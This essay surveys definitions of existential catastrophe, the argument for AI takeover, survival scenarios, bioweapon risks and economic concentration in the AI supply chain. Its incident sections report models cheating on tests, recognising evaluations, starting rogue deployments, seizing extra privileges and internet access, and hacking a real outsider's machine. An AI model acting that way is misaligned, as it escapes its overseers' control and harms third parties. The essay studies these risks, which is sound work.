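A catastrophe could meet the last definition even if people remained alive, numerous and prosperous. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people keep their influence as long as they can use their institutions to change the aims that AI systems pursue, challenge decisions and revise the whole arrangement, even if they don't supervise every machine or understand every system. A country that lets AI run its tax office, for example, has not lost power in this sense if parliament can take the job back.

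Irreversible collapse may be less likely than it sounds. Ord notes that civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and that survivors would inherit crops, livestock and ruins they could use. Reusing iron from old rails, for example, is easier than smelting it from ore. He thinks permanent collapse would need a further cause, such as climate change so extreme that the Earth could not support a new civilisation. He also warns that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so even an initially reversible collapse could end in extinction.

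Ord's own list of endpoints includes "unrecoverable dystopia" instead of disempowerment. The two overlap, but humans can be the rulers of a dystopia, and people can live pleasantly even if humanity is disempowered.

### The definitions on hard cases

The table applies each definition to four imaginary futures. A "no" is not a judgement that the event would be tolerable.

| Case | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Sienicki and Sienicki |
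|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies, and the survivors recover in 200 years | No | No | No, unless recovery looked unlikely | No |
| A world dictatorship falls after 100 years | No | Probably not | Only if it looked almost certain to last | No |
| A world dictatorship lasts for ever | Yes, if it wastes most of what was possible | Yes | Yes, if it destroys most of the future's value | Unclear |
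| A comfortable humanity decides nothing, for ever | Depends on what makes a future good | Yes, if much better futures are closed off | Depends on what makes a future good | Yes |

The first case would kill about four billion people, more than any disaster in history. Bostrom would still not count it as existential, because recovery in 200 years is fast on his timescale. Nor would Ord, who says that even a near-total disaster may look like a dark age thousands of years later. The Black Death killed between 20% and 50% of Europeans without destroying European civilisation. On Greaves's definition, the answer depends on the expected loss, judged beforehand. If the disaster brought a 10% chance that humanity would never recover, it would destroy about a tenth of the future's expected value, well below either threshold.

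The definitions differ more clearly on the 100-year dictatorship. Bostrom classes a temporary regime as endurable, and under Ord's definition, humanity's potential survives if people escape. For Greaves, the takeover counts as existential if, on the evidence available beforehand, the regime had a 99% chance of lasting for ever, whatever happened later. If people instead had an 80% chance of overthrowing it, the takeover would destroy only about a fifth of the future's expected value and would not count. Greaves's definition seems the most useful for someone deciding whether to resist, because they cannot know how long the regime will last. It also implies that humanity could recover from an existential catastrophe, which many readers will find strange.

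Everyone except Sienicki and Sienicki gives a fairly clear answer on whether a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom listed permanent repressive regimes as existential risks in 2002, both those that block further progress and those that use advanced technology for a narrow set of aims. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as a loss suffered by humanity, but they don't say how influence has to be distributed among people. Since a dictator is human too, their definition does not settle whether humanity still has influence when one ruler does.

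The hardest case to classify is a comfortable future in which AI systems make every important decision, nobody can change this, and people are healthy, rich and mostly happy. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the permanent loss of influence enough to make it an existential catastrophe, although they acknowledge that this involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter. For Greaves, the answer depends on whether most of the future's value comes from happiness or self-government. Bostrom allows that a world full of very happy minds might still lack some crucial ingredient, which would make it a flawed realisation of humanity's potential. Ord would count this future as existential if it locked humanity into something far below what it could have achieved. But if people could take back control and never bothered, he would say that they had squandered their potential without losing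 it.

### The case for special weight

Bostrom and Ord both build on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because after the first one the survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might continue for a billion years. The argument has four steps:

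1. People can recover from other disasters and learn from them, but not from an existential one.
2. The future that it would remove could be extremely long and good.
3. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and it is good if more people get to live good lives.
4. The loss is therefore much greater than the immediate deaths, and even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal.

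Bostrom quantifies the second step. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, the future holds 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then be worth an expected hundred million lives. From this he derives the rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

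The third step is the most disputed. On some views, nobody is harmed if future people never exist. Greaves also mentions philosophers who give priority to reducing suffering, or who think humans do so much damage to other animals that early human extinction might be good. Economists often discount future benefits. Ord points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, the entire future is worth only about 20 times as much as next year. He replies that discounting wellbeing itself in this way is absurd, because one person's headache in a million years would then outweigh the agony of a billion people in two million years.

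Ord also argues that existential risks deserve attention even if we count only people alive today, because extinction this century would probably kill all of them, many painfully. This is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't give permanence any special weight. If only present people matter, Parfit's second war is about 1% worse than his first, and a comfortable slide into disempowerment may hardly count as a harm.

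The first step is a weaker claim but harder to reject. Societies usually manage danger by trial and error. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. Bostrom argues that this cannot work when the first failure is final. Ord adds that even someone who suspects humanity does more harm than good should want to keep its options open, because later generations will know more about the question. Neither argument depends on the figure of 10^16 lives. They support extra caution about irreversible actions, but they don't show that existential risk should outrank everything else.

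### Whose ideal of the future

Critics object that the term "potential" assumes a contested ideal. One commenter on the Convergence Analysis article, who has written papers on the subject, attacks the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" behind the concept. Bostrom concedes that nobody can identify a "flawed" future without a view about what is good, but he says that extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive categories.

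Even stagnation seems less neutral than he suggests. A peaceful, fair society that lasted a million years with today's technology would count as an existential catastrophe because it never reached technological maturity. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as making a similar point, that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, irrevocably giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe.

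By this reasoning, a permanent ban on advanced AI might itself be an existential catastrophe, while a delay would do almost no harm, since Bostrom describes even several million years as "brief" in this context. But in the earlier paper, Bostrom observed that if a desirable future has to include the people who are alive now, a delay of eighty years could be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

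Defenders of the concept can reply that people with very different ideals agree about the worst outcomes. Hardly anyone wants a small, miserable population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem. This agreement makes the concept fairly secure for extinction and irreversible collapse. It helps much less with a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing, because whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on the values they disagree about.

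### Unknown permanence and tiny probabilities

Nobody can observe in advance that a loss will be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence of severe harm. For example, someone who argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by starting a terrible war must also show that the losses from that war could be permanent.

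Expected value makes this problem more manageable because we need only a probability of recovery, not proof that recovery is impossible. But we have no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate that probability. Bostrom answers that we can still act sensibly without one, just as someone who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has reason to stay out. That advice is easy to follow when you lose nothing by staying out, but by staying out of AI we could lose a great deal, including medical treatments that people need now.

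Bostrom also warns against taking very low estimates at face value. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the real chance is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

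Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes causes a different problem. Bostrom's larger estimate, which includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, is 10^52 lives. He gives this a 1% chance of being right and considers reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at 10^20 lives, but his own figures multiply to 10^30. An error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust this kind of calculation, because almost any guess about the far future would outweigh saving a billion people today.

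In a footnote, Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way. He also warns that speculative alarm could become an excuse for oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties.

The objection does not apply to everyone who worries about AI. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the subject, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimates for AI alone are at least as high. These estimates may be badly wrong, but they are not tiny, and a 10% chance of extinction would alarm even someone who cared only about people alive today.

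The objection has more force against arguments about individual decisions. Greaves points out that helping someone across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a permanent dictatorship, but so could not helping. Nobody can predict which, so the possibility gives no reason either way. Similarly, if a hospital delayed an AI diagnostic tool by a month, the effect on the risk of extinction would be minute and could go in either direction, so the decision should rest on what the tool does for patients. A rule that slows the whole industry might change the risk enough to matter, but its supporters would have to show how.

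## Sudden catastrophe through loss of control or AI-assisted weapons

People who fear a sudden existential catastrophe from AI usually describe either AI systems escaping human control and seizing power, or someone using AI to make a weapon that kills on an enormous scale. Loss of control is harder to believe in because it puts people in conflict with programs they wrote to serve them.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, calls such an event a takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) describes a world in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which even a president who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

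### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a takeover runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will surpass people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and war.
2. Training does not reliably give AI systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. Many different goals give a system reason to gain power.
4. People will fail to notice this, or fail to correct it, in time.
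5. Once people have lost power to AI systems, they will never get it back.

None of this requires AI to be conscious. It doesn't require malevolence either, as Sienicki and Sienicki also stress. A system has a "goal" in this sense if it selects actions because they promote some result.

### Ability

The first premise has gained the most support. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI has often moved quickly past human level. At the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best in a year. Progress has also sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is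 reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers think much of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

But overthrowing a government is a poorly specified task, and nobody can rehearse it in a realistic copy of the world. Go, by contrast, has fixed rules, and a program can play against itself millions of times. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to become skilled at seizing power later than at mathematics, but not to expect that they never will. They may also need less skill if people give them power voluntarily. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people may hand them a great deal of it, for instance over military and economic systems. This argument depends directly on how widely and quickly people deploy AI.

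### Goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom made well known, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, just as a skilled chemist can work on either medicines or poisons. On this view, a system could be clever enough to take over the world without being wise enough not to. The thesis establishes only that a very capable system with bad goals is possible, so anyone who thinks such a system is likely needs evidence about training.

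Developers reward results they can measure. If a model writes a program that passes every test but doesn't work, it still receives the full reward, and training reinforces the behaviour. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Critics can reply that the goals do not have to be exactly right. Bales allows that imperfect control might be enough to secure a minimal respect for people, and today's models give this some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Both views are reasonable, because the good behavior of a model that people can easily switch off is only weak evidence of how a model they can't switch off would behave.

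### Power

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals call for similar means. A system that trades shares and a system that designs vaccines could both do more with extra money and computers, and both would stop making progress if someone switched them off. So a system might seek power even though nobody trained it to and power is not its final goal.

How much an AI system would gain from seizing power depends on the scope of its goal. Bales contrasts a system that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. Only the second might gain from conquering a country. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals. Companies want agents that can handle longer and vaguer projects, but even long projects have limits, and most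 go faster if the agent avoids conflict with its owner.

### Noticing in time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a common reply in the popular press, that AI will not become dangerous overnight and so people will have many chances to step in. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since companies found them, published them and changed their practices. But Anthropic discovered one attack by its own model only after disclosing three others.

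Testing also has limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that more capable models are better at recognising tests. Models may therefore behave well only when they recognise one. A recent OpenAI study offers some evidence against this, finding that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The result is encouraging, but it concerns today's models and everyday misconduct.

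In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano doubts that current risk assessments would reveal trouble in time. He also worries that even if a company held back a very powerful model, someone might steal it, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak.

### Whether powerful AI would disempower people

Bales argues that even if AI systems become powerful, it is less obvious than it seems that people would lose power. "Power" can mean the ability to do things or the ability to make others do things. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek the ability to do things, and one party can gain this without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients benefit too.

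The argument therefore needs a reason why AI systems would gain at people's expense. One possibility is that they would control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales observes that this makes sense only in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Even then, AI systems might gain more from trade than from force, as countries often do. War is destructive, and people could fight back with AI systems of their own.

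AI systems could also take the land, energy and materials that people need. This could happen even if people were useless and harmless to them, so it doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone. The systems would, however, need goals so broad that hardly any amount of resources would be enough.

People could also lose some kinds of power and keep others. Bales distinguishes domination (AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation). He imagines a future in which people run the Earth well while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Almost everything that happened would be outside humanity's influence, but people could still live as they liked.

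The claim that people would lose power permanently needs a separate argument. Bales mentions that a system might disempower people only while it depended on them or they could threaten it, and then leave them alone. Defenders of the fifth premise can answer that a system with broad goals would have strong reason to stop people from regaining power, and that its hold on power would not end with old age, as a dictator's does.

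Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if we grant what Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume about AI's abilities and goals, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The assumption about abilities looks much less speculative now than when he wrote, though the assumption about unlimited goals has changed far less.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the question from the other end in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from the assumption that powerful AI would destroy humanity and then ask what could save it. In a reply to them, Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, discusses their four answers:

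- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Perfect safety:** people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity perishes only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. Someone who is fairly hopeful about every safeguard can therefore still estimate a higher risk than most people would accept from a power station.

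Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because haste could weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or hasty, and each safeguard fails 20% of the time in a careful world and 80% in a hasty one. Each still fails 50% of the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now 0.5 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 21%, more than three times the original figure.

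Failures can also offset one another, for example if a frightening failure of alignment persuades governments to ban further research. If we know only how often each safeguard fails, the possible range is wide:

| Chance that each safeguard fails | All four fail, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% | 90% |

Even if the safeguards aren't independent, their chances of failure can be multiplied as long as each figure is the chance that a safeguard fails *given that* the earlier ones have failed. Such figures are hard to guess. To estimate the last one, we would have to imagine a world in which AI has become extremely powerful, nobody has banned it and its goals are bad, and then judge how well people in that world could detect and disable it.

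Vredenburgh also doubts that a ban would come at the right moment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely than calm reflection to produce a ban, but the accident would have to be bad enough to shock governments without being an existential catastrophe. A rule of caution might not help either, because each new model adds only a little risk. A regulator who judges releases one at a time may approve them all, even if the total risk is unacceptable.

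### Cheating, hacking and takeover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong, including hidden abilities and models that recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

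METR staff checked Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

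Reassurance based on the models' limited abilities does not last long when those abilities are growing this fast. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, this time with far more data from Anthropic. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

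METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. The word "minimal" limits the finding, because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going once people look for it.

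Lesser misconduct is easier to observe. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. OpenAI tests whether its agents get around explicit refusals, hide the obstacles that kept them from finishing a task, or take destructive actions. In OpenAI's study of warnings, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

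Cheating by AI agents on tests supports the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, because no company wants to sell an agent that cheats. It is poor evidence that models seek power, because an agent that tampers with a test does so to pass it. Good test results also provide only limited reassurance, because an agent might behave well in every scenario that testers have tried and badly in one that nobody has thought of.

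The Hugging Face hack comes closer to a takeover. OpenAI's models gained extra privileges and internet access to get a better test score, a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Christiano thinks the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the models did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the case that the models acted of their own volition. This is a fair criticism of some of the more excited commentary, but the argument that loss of control is a risk requires only behaviour that reliably pushes towards a result, not volition.

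Other incidents look more like recklessness. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, could not, and looked for another way to finish. A misconfiguration in the test gave the model internet access, and it broke into a real organisation's machine. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an outsider. Its attempts to quit don't suggest that it was seeking power, but it still compromised the victim's machine. Better test security would have prevented the attack whatever the model's goals were.

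### What experts expect

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still calls the risk exceptionally high. He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Some gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean about 16%. Others answered a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The wording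 alone seems to have doubled the median, since a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind.

The low response rate is another problem, since worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Expertise in building AI may also not help much with forecasting its effects. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts more recently, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so many experts evidently judge the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

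The surveys show that serious concern is common among researchers, but they can't establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The two larger surveys predate the agents and incidents of 2026.

### Biological and chemical weapons

An AI model could help someone build a weapon capable of catastrophe without being misaligned, simply by doing what its user asks. The worry is that AI could give many more people the help that only trained specialists could once provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

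In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons. Anthropic sells its safeguards along with its models, but the warning is more credible because Amodei also admits that the company's filters hinder legitimate biologists and drive away customers.

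AI companies can leave their safety filters off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. Even with the knowledge to build a weapon, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid getting caught, so governments can also intervene in ways that don't involve AI.

### Why mass death need not be existential

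Even a pandemic that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the mid-1700s, and they would know far more than people did then. A chemical attack would normally affect a much smaller area. Neither would be existential unless something also killed the survivors or kept them from ever recovering.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament drew this distinction. The AI specialists' median estimate was 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme warming. It likewise found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, even for an AI system with that goal, because people are so numerous, scattered and adaptable.

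Loss of control over an AI system is more dangerous to the survivors of a catastrophe than a weapon in human hands. A virus can't seek out isolated people it missed, and a terrorist group that releases one may die of the disease itself. An AI system that treated survivors as a threat could keep acting against them for years. It could also cause an existential catastrophe with far fewer deaths, by keeping the survivors alive but permanently preventing them from regaining control.

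## Concentration of economic power

Even if AI systems obey every instruction, a few people could still end up with unchecked power. The most ordinary way this could happen is through business. If a handful of companies own the chips, data centres and models that everyone else needs, they may be able to dictate terms to customers, rivals and eventually governments.

### Four kinds of economic power

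Market share is one firm's portion of a market's sales or use. A firm controls a scarce input when other firms can't make their products without something it supplies. Ownership of wealth is a claim on assets such as shares, land or data centres. Influence over government is the ability to change what the state does, for instance by lobbying or threatening to move elsewhere.

A firm can have one kind of economic power without the others. OpenAI has a vast number of users but owns very little of the hardware it runs on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rents most of its computers from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The Dutch company ASML is little known outside the industry, but it alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A pension fund can own billions of dollars' worth of ASML shares and have almost no say over who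 gets those machines. Anthropic has many customers, but the US government still ordered it to cut off foreign nationals.

Power in one market can also help a firm gain power in another. A firm that controls an input can refuse to sell it to a competitor, which economists call foreclosure. For example, Anthropic rents computers from Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's. Google could hold Anthropic back by refusing to rent to it, but would lose a large customer.

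### How to measure concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated, about 3.3 in this example.

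US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and the example is well above that. They set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, according to the Department of Justice, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Wohlleben (2025) reports in *The Structural Presumption* that the Trump-appointed head of the Federal Trade Commission kept the 2023 rules.

The 1,800 threshold applies to mergers (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and a score above it is not illegal in itself. The authorities presume a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, they would contribute 30² = 900 instead of 400 + 100 = 500. The index would rise by 400 to 3,400, and the authorities would probably object. This rule would not apply if the largest firm grew just as much by winning customers.

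### From minerals to chatbots

In *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026), the economist Piyush Akimitsu compares the layers of AI production on this index. The table uses his July 2026 figures, except for the cloud row, which is based on third-quarter 2026 market shares from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The index for AI chips is a minimum because it counts only the largest firm.

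| Layer | Largest supplier | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | The largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, 26% | about 1,340 |
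| Use of AI models on one platform | The leading provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Production of AI's physical inputs is much more concentrated than production of the models, which get most of the public attention. The danger of this concentration is mainly loss of supply, not high prices. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but without gallium nobody can make the chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

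The 86% figure for Nvidia is an analyst's estimate and probably exaggerates its position. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of this comes from chips Google designed. Google's chips therefore provide nearly a fifth of the world total, which is hard to reconcile with 86% for Nvidia unless the estimate leaves out chips that companies make for their own use. Google has also begun selling its chips to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

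Ownership of AI hardware is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Shares of the cloud computing market, where Amazon has 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, are a worse guide, because only about a third of that market is specific to AI and Meta mostly uses its vast data centres itself.

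For models, the index depends on what we count. Akimitsu's 1,150 is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and Chinese models handle about two-thirds of its traffic, so the figure probably understates the dominance of the biggest American companies. The index is about 490 if we count new frontier models by developer. It is about 2,200 if we use Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used by five leading American developers and treat those five as the whole market. Akimitsu also groups frontier models by country, which gives a provisional 5,539 for 2026, nearly all of it due to the United States and China.

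No reliable market shares exist for consumer chatbots, because the companies count their users over different periods and many people use more than one.

The layers also overlap more than a table suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, and finds that one company often has several roles. A hospital may buy software from a small firm that rents a model from a second company, which rents computers from a third. The hospital then depends on a company it has no contract with. The map misses private deals, so there are probably more such links than it shows.

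### Why concentration might feed itself

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued early on, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, that the market for the most capable models would tend towards concentration. Their main reasons were economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper as a firm produces more, and economies of scope, which let one model serve many purposes. People who worry about concentration now usually describe four feedback loops.

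Training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a company with ten million users spends $100 per user, while a company with a billion users spends $1. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model.

A developer can use data from users' corrections and failed requests to find where its model goes wrong. A popular product produces more of this data, so it can improve faster, which attracts more users.

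**Unreleased models.** A company can use its best model for research before anyone outside has access to it. Suppose two companies are level, and one has a new model that makes its research 50% faster. If that company keeps the model to itself for six months, it makes nine months' progress and ends up three months ahead. If it does this with every new model, its lead grows, unless the rival can copy its discoveries. A rule that delayed only public release would increase this advantage. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants companies to wait before they use a new model to develop its successor. Waiting would shorten the head start.

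Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power. A very profitable firm can afford more lobbyists and has more to lose from new rules. This argument is about firms in general and doesn't measure how much AI companies have gained by lobbying.

The third loop is the newest and could be the strongest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's model Claude could do most of the task from start to finish, under human oversight, in 26% of the company's measured AI research work, up from below 1% in February. Research may not speed up in proportion, because people may still have to do the slowest parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed-up directly, but Anthropic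 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster, which suggests that it considers its know-how an advantage.

### How the prediction has held up

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, updated the argument by raising concerns about "tipping", in which one firm gets so far ahead that it takes the whole market, and vertical integration, in which one firm owns several layers of the supply chain. A summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, points out that some of their own evidence went against these concerns, including fierce price competition and a 17-month-old newcomer that had reached the top ranks.

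Two years later the market has not tipped, but firms have become more integrated. Google now designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and offers a popular chatbot. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents computers to Anthropic and Google. Integration has made some layers more competitive, though, because a firm that expands into a new layer becomes a rival there. Google's chips compete with Nvidia's. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time, while Amazon has lost three percentage points of market share in a year.

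The best evidence for the pessimists is the scale of investment, which hardly any newcomer could match. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

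The total is less solid than it looks. It adds short-term orders to leases that run for up to 30 years, the companies report their commitments differently, and some of the money is not for data centres at all. It also shows what the companies hope for, which may not be what they get. An analyst quoted by Day and Bang (2026), in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, says that four of them see AI computing as a market in which the winner takes all or most of the business. If so, most of them will be disappointed. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that the five spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their businesses generated in cash. (The danger that such spending poses to lenders is a separate matter.)

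Money does not guarantee a good model either, so the richest company does not automatically win. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued in May that only five companies had been able to pay for a cutting-edge model and that three of them, including Meta, had little to show for it. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage because they can't afford to try.

Open-weight models are the main evidence against this objection. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January they have lagged the best closed models by about four months, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company can't charge much for a model if customers will soon be able to download one as good. But open weights don't relieve the shortage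 of chips, and developers can stop publishing them.

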